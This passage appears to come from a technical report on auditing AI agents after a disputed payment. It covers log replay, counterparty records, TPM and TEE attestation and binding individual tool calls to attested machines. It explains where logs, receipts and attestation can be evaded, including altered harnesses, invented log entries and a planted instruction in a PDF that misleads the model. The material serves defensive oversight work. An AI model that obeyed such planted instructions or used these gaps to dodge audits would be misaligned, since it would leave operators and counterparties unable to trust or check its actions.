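Auditing one recorded run is a much smaller problem. A checker can go through 300 recorded tool calls one at a time to find out whether an approval came before each payment, and it is certain to finish. An auditor can also rerun a particular program on the recorded inputs to check whether it would have produced the recorded outputs. The original run ended, so a faithful repeat will too. Rice's theorem limits what an auditor can promise about future runs, but it has no bearing on whether the record of a past run is true, which is the question in the disputed payment.

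### Replaying the run on another machine

In 2010, Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, in *Accountable Virtual Machines*, turned this kind of repetition into an audit that requires no trusted hardware on the audited machine. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software. Their version records enough to repeat everything that happened inside it:

1. The auditor has a reference copy of the software that the operator is supposed to run.
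2. The operator runs the software in the virtual machine. A monitor logs every network message, and every event that the software could not have predicted, such as the exact moment of a timer signal.
3. Each outgoing message includes a signed hash of the log so far, which the recipient keeps.
4. The auditor later asks for the log, checks it against the hashes that recipients have kept, and replays it on a separate machine with the reference copy. If the replay sends different messages, the operator's machine was at fault.

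The conclusion that software cannot audit software is false here, even though all three premises of the argument for it are true. The operator controls its whole machine, including the monitor that writes the log. But if it edits the log, the log no longer matches the hashes that other people hold, and if it leaves the log alone, the reference software can't reproduce the messages that the altered software sent.

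Haeberlen and colleagues tested the system on the multiplayer game Counterstrike, in which players have an obvious motive to cheat on machines they control.

| Measure | Ordinary machine | Accountable virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Frames per second | 158 | 137 |
| Network round trip | 0.2 milliseconds | About 5 milliseconds |
| Data sent by the machine hosting the game | 22 kilobits per second | 215.5 kilobits per second |
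| Compressed log | None | About 148 MB per hour |

The frame rate fell by 13%, mostly because of the recording that replay needs. Auditing is slow because the auditor has to repeat the whole computation. One log covered 2,216 seconds and took 2,031 seconds to audit. An auditor can check selected stretches instead, but may then miss a fault that permanently changed the machine's state during an unchecked stretch.

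Haeberlen and colleagues examined 26 cheats from internet forums and judged that the system would detect all of them. They ran only four, and it detected all four. They acknowledged that players could redesign 22 of the 26 to avoid detection. For instance, a program that aims the player's weapon could run outside the virtual machine and send false mouse movements into it. The replay would accept these because it cannot distinguish them from the player's own. It also accepts any bug in the reference copy as correct behaviour. The prototype could use only one processor core, and replay for several cores had substantially higher overhead at the time.

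In principle, the manufacturer's harness could run this way. If someone had removed the check on new bank accounts, the approved harness would stop where the altered one went ahead, and the replay would fail. If a planted instruction had misled the model, the replay would succeed, because the approved harness had handled its inputs as designed. Replay could therefore distinguish an altered harness from a misled model, even though the bank's statement would look the same in both cases.

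The model provider would have to sign its replies for this to work. Otherwise the manufacturer could invent a reply requesting the payment, and the harness would replay it without an error. Checking that the model really produced the reply is a separate and harder problem, because it means repeating the model's computation.

### Records on other people's computers

Sending the log elsewhere is a simpler way to get some of this independence. Schneier and Kelsey designed their changing keys for machines that are often offline. They say a machine with a fast and reliable connection can just send each entry to the trusted machine as it writes it. They also mention Clifford Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder could not erase the record. The manufacturer could have its harness send entries to a server run by its insurer, on which the manufacturer's administrators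 have no account. The administrators could still make the harness send a false entry, but they couldn't change an entry after it was sent.

Separate organisations can also protect each other's logs. In an extension of Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, logging machines regularly record one another's latest hashes. A company that wanted to rewrite its log undetected would then also have to alter logs on other organisations' machines.

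Counterparties, the outside companies that took part in the events, can provide better evidence because they record what they received themselves. Hugging Face's platform logs of the July 2026 attack were records of this kind. In the disputed payment, an auditor could ask the bank for its technical logs as well as the statement, and could approach the companies that host the manufacturer's email and the model. If all three kept detailed logs, their records might look like this:

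| Explanation | Email host | Model provider | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | The PDF arrived before the payment | A request containing the PDF's text, and a reply that called for the payment | A request from the company's server |
| Different model | Possibly the PDF | No matching request to the approved model | A request from the company's server |
| Altered harness | Possibly the PDF | Possibly the same as for a planted instruction | A request from the company's server |
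| Person using the credentials | Possibly the PDF | No matching request | A request from possibly any machine |
| PDF added to the log afterwards | No PDF | No request containing its text | Depends on who really paid |

The last row matters most because an auditor can't detect a competent rewrite of the manufacturer's log from that log alone. An employee who invented the PDF afterwards would also have to insert it into two other companies' records. However, a planted instruction and an altered harness might leave the same traces with all three companies, so the auditor would still need something like replay to tell them apart.

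Counterparty records have practical limits too. Companies delete logs, and may refuse to share them without a court order. They may also be liable themselves. A bank that failed to question an unusual payment, for example, has a stake in what its records show, although it would probably find it hard to falsify them in a way that also matched the model provider's.

Often there is no counterparty. No outside company took part when someone or something changed the supplier's bank details in the manufacturer's own database before the payment. The same is true of much of what agents do, such as reading, editing and deleting files.

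### Receipts from the same machine

Some designs for agents add cryptography without adding independence. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) proposes sending every tool call through a wrapper that hashes the call's inputs and result. A signing service turns these hashes into a receipt with the tool's name, the time and a signature. Smaller models, called audit agents, compare the receipts with written rules. If an action looks suspicious, the system asks the agent to justify it and can block its tools.

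Gupta describes the receipts as proof of what was actually executed. They are useful evidence of what an agent did, provided the agent can't reach the signing key or call tools without the wrapper. They offer much weaker protection against a dishonest operator, because Gupta's implementation runs the signing service locally, alongside the agent, and the machine's administrator could obtain a valid signature on an invented receipt.

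A receipt can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with the system. Holmwood's decoy tool reported success without doing anything, and it would still get a genuine receipt. When the agent has to justify an action, the system signs and stores its explanation, but that doesn't make the explanation more reliable.

Gupta tested the design in 150 episodes, using models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. It detected violations in 11.9 seconds on average, compared with 21.8 seconds for a simpler log monitor. The auditor could perfectly reconstruct the sequence of actions in 85% of episodes, up from 73% with the log monitor. The paper's figures do not always agree. The false alarm rate is below 7% in the text but 9% in the results table, and the time to stop a violation is about six seconds in the text but 9.2 seconds in the table. The text also reports a 12.4% cut in detection time, but the times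 in the table work out at 45%. The results are therefore weak evidence even about misbehaving agents, the problem they address. They include no test in which an operator attacks the signing service.

Moving the signing service to an outside company would stop the operator from using the key freely or backdating receipts, without any new hardware. The operator could still send the service false hashes, because the wrapper would remain on the operator's machine.

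### Independence from the audited party

Software can audit software, but a record can't be used to clear a party that controlled how the record was made, stored and checked. An auditor who is independent of that party at one of these stages can catch some lies but not others. Outside storage exposes later rewriting, a counterparty's own observations can expose a false entry, and replay against a reference copy can expose altered software.

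Sokolov's analogy fits this version better than the stronger one. Sokolov compares hardware attestation to an aircraft's flight recorder, which investigators trust because people outside the airline build, seal and open it. That trust depends on who controls the recorder. Sokolov also concedes that hardware attestation doesn't remove the auditor's need for trust but shifts it to the chip's manufacturer and whoever checks the chip's attestations.

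The case for hardware is strongest when no independent party saw the event, as with the change to the supplier's bank details. Only the manufacturer's server recorded that change, and its administrator could control all the software on it. A chip in the server could provide the missing independent evidence if the administrator can't alter what the chip measures or use its key to sign something false.

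## How does a chip prove what software it is running?

The manufacturer's administrator can install any program on the server, so a chip that reports on the server's software must be able to expose a program the administrator wants to hide. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) attempts this by storing measurements, which are hashes of software taken before it runs, and signing reports of them. *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the TPM specification from the industry body Trusted Computing Group, requires the TPM's memory to be separate from the computer it reports on. The TPM can be its own chip or code that runs on the main processor in a special mode. Either way, the computer can use it only through a fixed set of commands, none of which writes a chosen value into the registers that hold the measurements.

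### Measured boot

These registers return to fixed starting values when the computer restarts. Apart from such a reset, the only way to change one is an operation called extend:

new = H(old || H(component))

The TPM joins the register's old value and the component's hash end to end (the || in the formula), hashes the result, and stores the new hash in the register. One register can therefore cover any number of components.

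In a measured boot, each component hashes the next one before starting it. On the server that runs the purchasing agent, the sequence could be:

1. After a restart, the processor runs a small piece of starting code. Nothing has measured this code, so it is a root of trust.
2. The starting code hashes the boot loader, extends the register with the hash, and starts the boot loader.
3. The boot loader does the same with the operating system.
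4. The operating system does the same with the harness, if someone has configured it to measure applications.

In a toy version, every hash has two digits. To extend the register, the TPM writes the old value and the component's hash side by side as a four-digit number, divides it by 97 and keeps the remainder. In the right-hand column, someone has altered the operating system, which changes its hash from 58 to 59.

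| Component | Hash | Register, approved system | Register, altered system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | None | 00 | 00 |
| Boot loader | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Operating system | 58, or 59 if altered | 30 | 31 |
| Harness | 46 | 39 | 42 |

The altered operating system now controls what the TPM receives next. It could run a different harness and still report the approved harness's hash, 46. But the boot loader recorded the operating system's hash before starting it, so the register ends at 42 instead of 39. No command sets the register back to 39, and the altered system can only extend it again. In the toy version, extending it with 10 would bring it to 39 (4,210 divided by 97 leaves a remainder of 39), but with a real hash function, finding such a value is infeasible.

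The TPM doesn't stop the altered system from running. The specification allows a computer to enter any state, including an insecure one, but requires it to report that state accurately.

### The signed quote

A quote proves the register values to someone at a distance:

1. The auditor sends a nonce and lists the registers it wants to check.
2. The TPM hashes the values of those registers together and signs the result along with the nonce. According to a TPM tutorial hosted by Broken by Design (2021), the signature also covers the TPM's firmware version, its clock and its count of restarts.
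3. The server returns the quote, the register values and a log that lists each measurement separately.
4. The auditor checks the signature and the nonce, recomputes the registers from the log, and compares each log entry with the hash it expects.

The log needs no protection of its own, because an altered log would no longer produce the signed register values.

The nonce stops the server from reusing a quote that it saved before someone altered the software. It shows that the TPM signed the quote after the auditor's request, although the measurements may date from a restart weeks earlier. An operator could run an altered system and then restart the server with the approved one before the auditor requests a quote. If the auditor has an earlier quote, the restart count will show that the server has restarted since, but not what it ran in between.

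The administrator can send commands to the TPM, so the specification has to stop them from getting a signature on a fake quote. It does this by restricting the attestation key, which signs quotes. Every report the TPM generates begins with a fixed marker, and the TPM will not use this key to sign outside data that begins with the same marker.

The auditor also needs to know that the attestation key belongs to a real TPM. Manufacturers typically give each TPM a unique endorsement key and a certificate for it. A certificate authority can then encrypt a challenge that only a TPM with both the endorsement key and the new attestation key can answer, and certify the attestation key if the answer is correct. A separate platform certificate is a signed statement that the TPM is properly attached to this computer. This matters because a TPM accepts whatever hashes it receives, so a real TPM wired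 to the wrong machine would produce a misleading quote with a valid signature.

### Isolated virtual machines

A TPM records the operating system but doesn't protect it afterwards. An administrator may be able to change the running harness in memory without changing the registers. A trusted execution environment (TEE) also isolates software while it runs. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, mainly from the hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer and can normally read and change everything in them.

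*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's design, in which a small separate processor on the chip, the AMD Secure Processor, creates an encryption key for each virtual machine. The hypervisor never has this key, so it can read only encrypted memory. Encryption alone would not stop it from replacing a page of memory with an older copy, so the hardware also keeps a table of which page belongs where. Tampering triggers a fault that the virtual machine can detect.

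The Secure Processor measures the virtual machine while loading it, one page of memory at a time. For each page, it hashes together the previous result, a hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and permissions. As with extending a TPM register, loading the same pages in a different order gives a different final value. In a typical launch, the measurement covers the virtual machine's firmware, the core of its operating system (the kernel) with its start-up options, and a small initial file system. It does not cover disks the virtual machine opens later or code it downloads, so a harness stored on such a disk is outside the measurement unless the measured software checks it.

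TDX works similarly, but Intel calls the launch measurement MRTD and adds run-time registers, which software can extend after the launch. *Attestation Report*, documentation from the vendor enclaive, gives the same extend formula for these registers and says the firmware uses one of them for the operating system's kernel and start-up options. An auditor who checks only MRTD could therefore miss a changed kernel. *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a system for confidential AI, explains who signs the TDX quote.

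| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement at launch | One hash, built up while the virtual machine is under construction | One hash, built up page by page |
| Measurements after launch | Run-time registers | None in the report itself; software such as a virtual TPM can add them |
| Signer | A separate protected program on the host, called a quoting enclave | The AMD Secure Processor |
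| Field for the requester's data | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |

When the software inside the virtual machine requests a report, it fills the 64-byte field, which the signature covers. The field can hold the auditor's nonce or a hash of an agent's action. It can also hold the hash of an encryption key, which shows that a connection using that key ends inside the attested virtual machine.

AMD derives each chip's signing key from secrets fused into the chip and from its firmware versions. A chip with outdated firmware signs with a different key, so a verifier can reject it. The key's certificate also identifies the physical chip, so an auditor can tell which machine signed the report. Some cloud companies use an alternative key that hides the chip's identity, and the auditor then learns only that some genuine AMD chip signed the report. With either key, a report counts as evidence only if the key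 stays secret, and researchers have extracted the secret behind the chip-specific key from one generation of AMD's chips.

### An operator inside the protected area

TDX and SEV-SNP were made for customers who don't trust the company whose computers they rent. They use encryption to keep that company out, but in an audit of an agent, the suspect may be the customer. The manufacturer chose the software in its virtual machine, and if that software lets an administrator log in, the administrator can edit the harness and the log despite the encryption.

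Isolation protects against the operator only if the measured software gives the operator no access. The virtual machine would need to start without administrator accounts or remote access, and to block changes to the harness. The auditor can then use the launch measurement to confirm that the manufacturer started this closed version, and the hardware prevents the host from changing it afterwards. AMD's design also lets the virtual machine's owner sign the expected measurement in advance, and the Secure Processor then won't complete a launch that doesn't match it.

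Asad and colleagues say that SEV-SNP relies on whoever physically hosts the machine not to attack the chip or its memory connections. If the manufacturer keeps the server in its own building, the host is the party being audited. Evidence from a machine rented from a cloud company is therefore probably stronger in a dispute with the supplier, provided the manufacturer and the cloud company don't collude.

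### Adding a GPU

Large language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are outside the processor's protected area. A provider or operator that wants to attest to the machine running the model must therefore include the GPU. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, studied NVIDIA's method and point out that the GPU can't provide this protection alone. It works only with a virtual machine isolated by a technology such as TDX or SEV-SNP. Joining the two takes several steps:

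1. NVIDIA's driver inside the virtual machine agrees on encryption keys with the GPU, because the connection between them runs through hardware that the host can observe.
2. The virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce.
3. The GPU returns a report that includes the nonce. It signs with a key derived from identities that NVIDIA built into the chip during manufacture.
4. A verifier, which may run inside the virtual machine, compares the report with the values that NVIDIA publishes for that version of the driver and firmware.
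5. The virtual machine adds the GPU's report to its own attestation.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes the last step for a system that rents out other people's computers. The system places the GPU's report and machine details in the data field of the TDX quote, so one signature covers both. The field holds only 64 bytes, so it presumably contains a hash of them. *C8s* (2026), a design for running many such virtual machines together, puts the GPU's evidence in a combined report for each machine, with the main processor as the anchor of trust.

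When a model runs on several GPUs, the connections between them also need protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Blackwell hardware encrypts these connections too, which protects the model's weights, the prompts and the generated text throughout.

The GPU's report shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is running in its confidential mode with known firmware, but it doesn't identify the AI model. The weights reach the GPU as data from the virtual machine, so the virtual machine's software has to take the measurements that identify them.

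Outsiders also have few ways to check how the GPU produces its report. Much of the firmware is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to infer how it works by intercepting traffic and reading patents. An NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents differ on which part of the chip handles attestation. Gu and colleagues say this doesn't affect security, because both parts are inside the trusted area, but the discrepancy shows how much an auditor has to rely on the manufacturer's word.

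### Who checks the evidence

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published a common vocabulary for attestation in 2023 as RFC 9334. In this document, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define five main roles. If the manufacturer audits its own purchasing agent, the roles might be filled like this:

| Role | Task | In the manufacturer's own audit |
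|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The manufacturer's server, with its TPM or TEE |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware and signing keys | The chip maker |
| Reference-value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The harness's supplier, or the manufacturer's developers if they built or modified it |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the expected measurements, under a set policy | The manufacturer's security team, or a service it hires |
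| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The manufacturer's managers |

Only the endorser has to be an outsider, so the manufacturer's own developers can supply the expected hashes. If they do, they can add the hash of a harness that doesn't check new bank accounts. The chip will sign an accurate quote and the security team's verifier will find a match, but that match will be of little use to the supplier.

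Sokolov presents the separation of these roles as the architecture's main advantage over a self-report. But Birkholz and colleagues explicitly allow one organisation to hold any combination of them, so independence depends on who agrees to take each role. In the disputed payment, the supplier and the insurer are relying parties along with the managers, because they also need to decide what to believe. The insurer could run the verifier itself and fix the verifier's policy when it sells the cover. The company that supplies the harness could publish the expected hashes. The manufacturer would then control only the attester.

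The route the evidence takes also affects who can check it. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the server sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to others. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence itself and forwards it to a verifier. The background-check model suits a dispute better, because the supplier could have a verifier of its own choice check the same quote.

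### What a match means

If the signature, nonce and measurements are all correct, the auditor can conclude that genuine hardware loaded this exact software. For the disputed payment, that would be strong evidence that no one had altered the harness before it started.

A matching measurement would not show that the harness was any good. Asad and colleagues stress that a measurement identifies software without describing its behaviour, and that a program with a hidden back door still produces a valid one. The approved harness would match on every run even if its check on new bank accounts was weak or its model obeyed an instruction planted in a PDF.

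A match also doesn't show that the software remained uncompromised, because the launch measurement is complete before the harness reads its first invoice. If a malicious file exploits a bug in the harness an hour later, the next quote will still carry the same launch measurement. Run-time registers don't solve this, because they change only when software extends them, and an attacker who has taken over that software has no reason to extend them.

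A mismatch also needs interpretation, because it may come from fraud, a routine update or a changed start-up option. With a TPM, the auditor can use the log to find the component that differs. AMD's launch measurement is a single hash, so the auditor may have to test possible combinations of components until one produces the same hash. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) warns that one wrong signal could lead to AI hardware worth millions being condemned.

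The same article says that attestation has no effect on security if nobody reads the verifier's results, and it recommends tying permissions to them. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware* gives the example of a key service that releases the key to a virtual machine's disk only after the machine's measurements match the expected values. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a bank's system might refuse to deal with a machine that isn't known to be in a good state. If the manufacturer's bank had done this, a server with an altered harness might have been unable to pay.

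### Expected values and reproducible builds

A verifier can't identify software from its hash alone, so it has to know in advance which hashes to accept. For SEV-SNP, an open-source tool can compute the expected launch measurement from the firmware, the kernel, the initial file system, the start-up options and the number of virtual processors. But a matching measurement shows an outside auditor only that the server ran the files the manufacturer provided. The auditor still has to check that those files were built from source code that someone can read.

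A reproducible build connects the hash to the published source code. The auditor compiles that code independently and should get the same file, byte for byte, and so the same hash. Asad and colleagues list several things that prevent this, including a date stamped into the file, a software library without a fixed version, and a compiler whose output varies. Any of these changes the measurement even though the program works the same way. If the build isn't reproducible, the auditor has to take the developer's word that the hash belongs to the published code. Even a reproducible build doesn't rule out Thompson's corrupt compiler if everyone uses the same compiler.

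The auditor also needs to know when a hash joined the approved list. After the disputed payment, the manufacturer could add the altered harness's hash and claim it had always been there. A transparency log prevents this. It is a public or witnessed list whose past entries nobody can change unnoticed. The manufacturer or its supplier would enter each version's hash before using it, and verifiers would reject any hash that wasn't in the log. The Trusted Computing Group notes that such a log doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software, but does stop an operator from running a malicious version and hiding it. The manufacturer could still enter a bad version and hope nobody looked, but the entry would remain as evidence.

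If a company can't publish its source code, an independent auditor could examine the code in private and publish the hash of the version it examined. Many customers could then rely on that hash. Verifiers can also check who signed the software instead of its exact hash. This is convenient for a harness that is updated often, but it requires trusting whoever holds the signing key. If the manufacturer signs its own harness, a dishonest employee with access to the key could sign an altered version.

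### Model weights, prompts and tool definitions

Standard measurements were designed for operating systems, not agents. They usually cover the firmware and the kernel, so a change to the model or its instructions may not alter the measurements. Sokolov acknowledges that attesting to a particular model requires measuring the model file, which not all deployments do.

Sokolov tested this idea on a TPM emulated in software, extending one register with a digest that stood in for the model. The check passed with the expected digest. When Sokolov substituted a different digest, as if someone had swapped the model, the signature was still valid but the register no longer matched. The check also rejected an old quote presented with a new nonce. The test shows that the procedure works, but it involved no real model or hardware protection.

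Phala's *Attestation fields*, documentation from a company that hosts applications in TEEs, shows how a working service can extend the chain. It hashes the file that describes a customer's application and adds the hash to one of TDX's run-time registers. For the purchasing agent, each further item would need a similar decision:

| Item | What someone would have to do |
|---|---|
| Harness | Include it in the measured launch files, or have the measured operating system hash it before starting it |
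| Settings, such as the check on new bank accounts | Hash the settings file and any later change to it |
| Model weights | Hash the weights on the machine that runs the model, before loading them |
| Standing instructions | Hash the exact text that the harness puts in the prompt |
| Tool definitions | Hash each definition, and do so again if a tool's supplier can change it during the run |

The order of these steps matters because a hash is only as reliable as the software that computes it. An unmeasured harness could hash the approved instructions and then send the model different ones. If the harness is measured and its source code is public, an auditor can read the code to confirm that it hashes the same instructions it sends to the model.

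Hashing the weights doesn't require anyone to publish them. A model provider could give an evaluator access to a model, let the evaluator record the hash of its weights, and later prove that its servers loaded the same weights. The evaluator would have to compute the hash or watch the provider compute it, because otherwise the provider could give the hash of a different model.

The invoices and emails that an agent reads arrive after the launch, so no list of expected values can include them. The harness can hash them as they arrive, but an auditor can compare those hashes only with the documents themselves. For the disputed PDF, such a hash could show that the harness received this exact file, but not who wrote it.

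## How can a single agent action be tied to an attested machine?

A quote identifies the software that a machine loaded, but it contains nothing about any particular payment. The manufacturer could give an auditor a valid quote from its server together with a log entry that somebody typed by hand. To connect the two, the hardware's signature has to cover the action as well as the measurements. Software can arrange this when it requests a quote by filling the quote's data field with a hash of the action (output binding) or of a key that will sign later actions (key binding).

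### Output binding

For a payment by the purchasing agent, output binding would work like this:

1. The bank, the insurer or another outside party sends a nonce.
2. The harness writes down the exact tool call, including the account number and the amount, and hashes it.
3. The harness puts this hash and the nonce in the data field and requests a quote.
4. The hardware signs the field together with the measurements.
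5. The auditor later hashes the tool call in the log and compares the result with the hash in the quote.

If anyone changes a digit of the account number in the log, the hashes no longer match. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so the hash and a 32-byte nonce exactly fill the 64-byte field of a TDX or SEV-SNP report.

The method protects against the operator only if nobody except the harness can fill the field. A TPM signs whatever bytes the requester supplies, so on a server with an ordinary TPM, the administrator could leave the approved software running, invent a payment record and request a quote for it. In a virtual machine isolated by TDX or SEV-SNP, the request has to come from the software inside, so the administrator can't obtain a quote for an invented action if that software gives them no access.

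Each action needs its own quote. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used output binding with a working agent on Amazon's cloud, and each quote took about 98 milliseconds to produce. At that speed, quotes would add about 29 seconds to a run of 300 tool calls, which is tolerable because the model usually takes seconds per call. The nonces may be harder to arrange, since an outside party has to supply one for every payment, including those the agent makes at night. Sokolov notes that the IETF's attestation architecture also allows two alternatives to nonces: timestamps from synchronised clocks, or an epoch identifier, which is a value that one party sends to many machines and replaces at intervals.

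### Key binding

Key binding uses the hardware once and then relies on ordinary signatures:

1. At startup, the measured harness creates a pair of keys inside the TEE and keeps the private key there.
2. The harness puts the hash of the public key in the data field and requests one quote.
3. It signs every tool call with the private key.
4. The auditor checks the quote, confirms that it contains the hash of the public key, and then uses that key to check each signature.

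Signatures take far less time than quotes. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), which proposes a system for agents that work across organisations, measured the system's security checks on a laptop. All the checks for a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds, most of it spent verifying signatures. At that rate, 300 calls would take about a twentieth of a second. The comparison with Amazon's quotes is rough because the machines and tasks differ, but the gap is large enough that these differences hardly matter.

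The saving makes the evidence less fresh, because the quote describes the TEE when it created the key, and the signatures may come days later. The auditor can ask for a new quote from time to time. Output binding's fresh quotes help less here than they seem to, because the launch measurement in them stays the same after an attacker takes over the running harness.

| | Output binding | Key binding |
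|---|---|---|
| Hardware work | One quote per action | One quote per key |
| What a fresh nonce shows | The hardware signed after the auditor sent the nonce | The key signed after the auditor sent the nonce, but the quote may be older |
| An intruder who controls the harness | Can obtain quotes for invented actions | Can sign invented actions |
| A thief who has copied the signing key | Not applicable, as the harness has no signing key | Can sign invented actions on any computer until the auditor rejects the key |

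A thief with the chip's attestation key could defeat both methods. A thief with only the harness's key can also backdate entries, because a signature doesn't carry a reliable date. Replacing the key daily therefore limits the damage only if an outside party has already received each day's entries.

### One signature for many actions

An operator can also use one quote to cover many actions by putting them in a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes like the one in Crosby and Wallach's tamper-evident log. A toy version can combine two hashes by the same rule as the toy TPM, writing them side by side, dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. Four log entries have the hashes 17, 52, 48 and 21.

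| Hashes to combine | Number to divide by 97 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice (17) and change of bank details (52) | 1,752 | 06 |
| Payment (48) and bank's reply (21) | 4,821 | 68 |
| The two remainders above (06 and 68) | 0668 | 86 |

Only the top hash, 86, has to go into the quote. To prove that the payment is in the log, the manufacturer gives the auditor the payment's entry and two other hashes, 21 and 06. The auditor combines the payment's hash, 48, with 21 to get 68, then 06 with 68 to get 86. If someone had altered the payment so that its hash was 61, the auditor would get 28 instead of 86.

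Proving that an entry is in a log of four takes two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one. A proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries therefore takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. The tree also lets the manufacturer prove one payment without showing the auditor its dealings with other suppliers.

If the harness requested a quote for the top hash every hour, an intruder could still alter entries from the current hour. And a proof that one entry is in the log doesn't show that the log is complete. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* tested a signed, chained log, which detected changes to the identity, model, time, tool or arguments in an entry, but not the deletion of entries from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be. The harness could close most of this gap by including the number of entries in each quote and sending the quote to the insurer.

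Some draft internet standards for agents already use these methods. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) combines attestation with transparency logs to record agents' conversations, and IETF's *AGTP-TRUST* (2026) accepts a proof of inclusion in such a log as one way to verify an agent.

### An experiment with four cases

When Sokolov swapped a model's digest on an emulated TPM, the swap was one case in a larger test of output binding. The test began with what Sokolov calls an action evidence package, a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what the outcome was. Sokolov combined the hash of the outcome with a nonce and had the emulated TPM sign them in a quote. A simple verifier then checked four cases:

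| What the verifier received | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A quote from the approved state with the current nonce | Attested | The signature, nonce and registers were all correct |
| A quote made after the model's digest had changed | Contested | The signature was valid, but a register didn't match |
| An old quote in answer to a new nonce | Expired | The quote contained the wrong nonce |
| A forged outcome with a genuine quote | Rejected | The quote contained the hash of a different outcome |

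The result combines a verdict on the machine with a verdict from the action record. The second verdict is "authorised", "unauthorised" or "indeterminate". Nine combinations are possible, but the test produced only three because the record was always an authorised one.

Sokolov considers "authorised, contested" the most interesting combination, because the log looks proper but the machine was not in the state the operator claimed. The disputed payment could fall into this category if someone had removed the harness's check on new bank accounts. If the payment instead came from a planted instruction, the machine would be "attested". Whether the payment counted as authorised would then depend on the rules, such as whether a person had to approve the new account.

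The rejection of the forged outcome shows only that nobody can attach a false outcome to an existing quote. It doesn't rule out an operator obtaining a new quote for a false outcome, which the administrator of a machine with an ordinary TPM could probably do.

Apart from the use of an emulated TPM, Sokolov openly states these limits:

- The verifier didn't check whether the signing key belonged to a genuine chip.
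- The action record was synthetic, and no real agent took part.
- The verdicts correspond only provisionally to the IETF's draft formats for attestation results.
- Each verdict had only one test. "Expired" should also cover lapsed keys and certificates, for instance, but the experiment tried only a replayed quote.

Language models often choose words partly at random, so the same invoice may not produce the same tool call twice. Output binding still connects the actual outcome to the state of the machine, but an auditor may not be able to confirm it by running the model again. Sokolov says a rerun could do this only if the attested state included the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator. The numerical software would also have to stay fixed, because parallel hardware can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently.

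Sokolov doesn't claim to have invented the mechanism. Intel's older SGX technology already had a data field for this purpose, and a system called Keylime continuously checks machines' TPM quotes. The new part is combining a hardware verdict with a record of who authorised the action.

### A TRACE record, field by field

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a proposed standard format for this kind of record. AgenTrust's *TRACE* (2026) presents version 0.1, which the project launched in June 2026. In August, OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, contributed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The foundation says OPAQUE, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, which Aaraj heads, developed it jointly. Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, says OPAQUE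 developed it with support from the others. AMD and Intel also make chips that produce the underlying evidence.

The example record published with version 0.1 happens to describe an agent that processes payments:

| Field | Content in the example | Likely origin of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | TRACE version 0.1 | The format |
| Issue time | A count of seconds | A clock that the software reads |
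| Subject | An identifier for the payments agent | The organisation that runs it |
| Model | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a version and a hash of the weights | The model provider, if it supplies them |
| Runtime | AMD SEV-SNP, a launch measurement and a link to AMD | The chip |
| Policy | A hash of the rules for tool calls, their version, and whether the system enforces them | Software in the TEE |
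| Data class | "Confidential" | The operator's own classification |
| Tool transcript | A hash of the tool calls, and their number, three | Software in the TEE |
| Build provenance | The service that built the software, a hash, and a supply-chain security level | The build service |
| Appraisal | "Affirming", with the verifier's address and policy | The verifier |
| Transparency | A link to an entry in a public log | The log |
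| Confirmation key | The public half of a signing key | Software in the TEE |

The confirmation key makes this a case of key binding. The chip's signature supports the runtime field most directly. It can also support the key, the policy and the transcript if the measured software handles them correctly. But the chip can't check whether a document was confidential, so a valid signature shows only that the software recorded it as confidential. A well-formed record can also contain a wrong date. In this example, the issue time converts to 23 June 2025, but the link to the public log is dated 23 June 2026, which is presumably a slip.

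The record also contains only a hash of the tool calls, so an auditor who wants to know which account the agent paid would still need the calls themselves.

### How TRACE works in practice

AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026) documents the reference implementation, a gateway between an agent and its tools. MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. Before it handles any calls, the gateway hashes its own code, settings and rules into the hardware's report. It then checks each tool call against the rules and adds the call and the decision to a hash-chained log. It signs a record with a key that stays inside the TEE. By default, it produces one record per session and treats an attestation as fresh for 24 hours.

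An auditor has to check how the operator configured the gateway. In its default mode, it blocks calls that break the rules. In advisory mode, it logs a violation but lets the call through, and in silent mode it neither logs nor blocks anything.

The gateway can also run without protective hardware, but then its records have a signature and no hardware evidence. *cMCP* (2026), the project's page from June, listed software as the automatic fallback if the gateway found no suitable chip. According to later documentation, the gateway now will not start without one unless someone turns on developer mode. Because the administrator holds the signing key in software mode, they can rewrite its records as easily as any other log signed with a key they hold.

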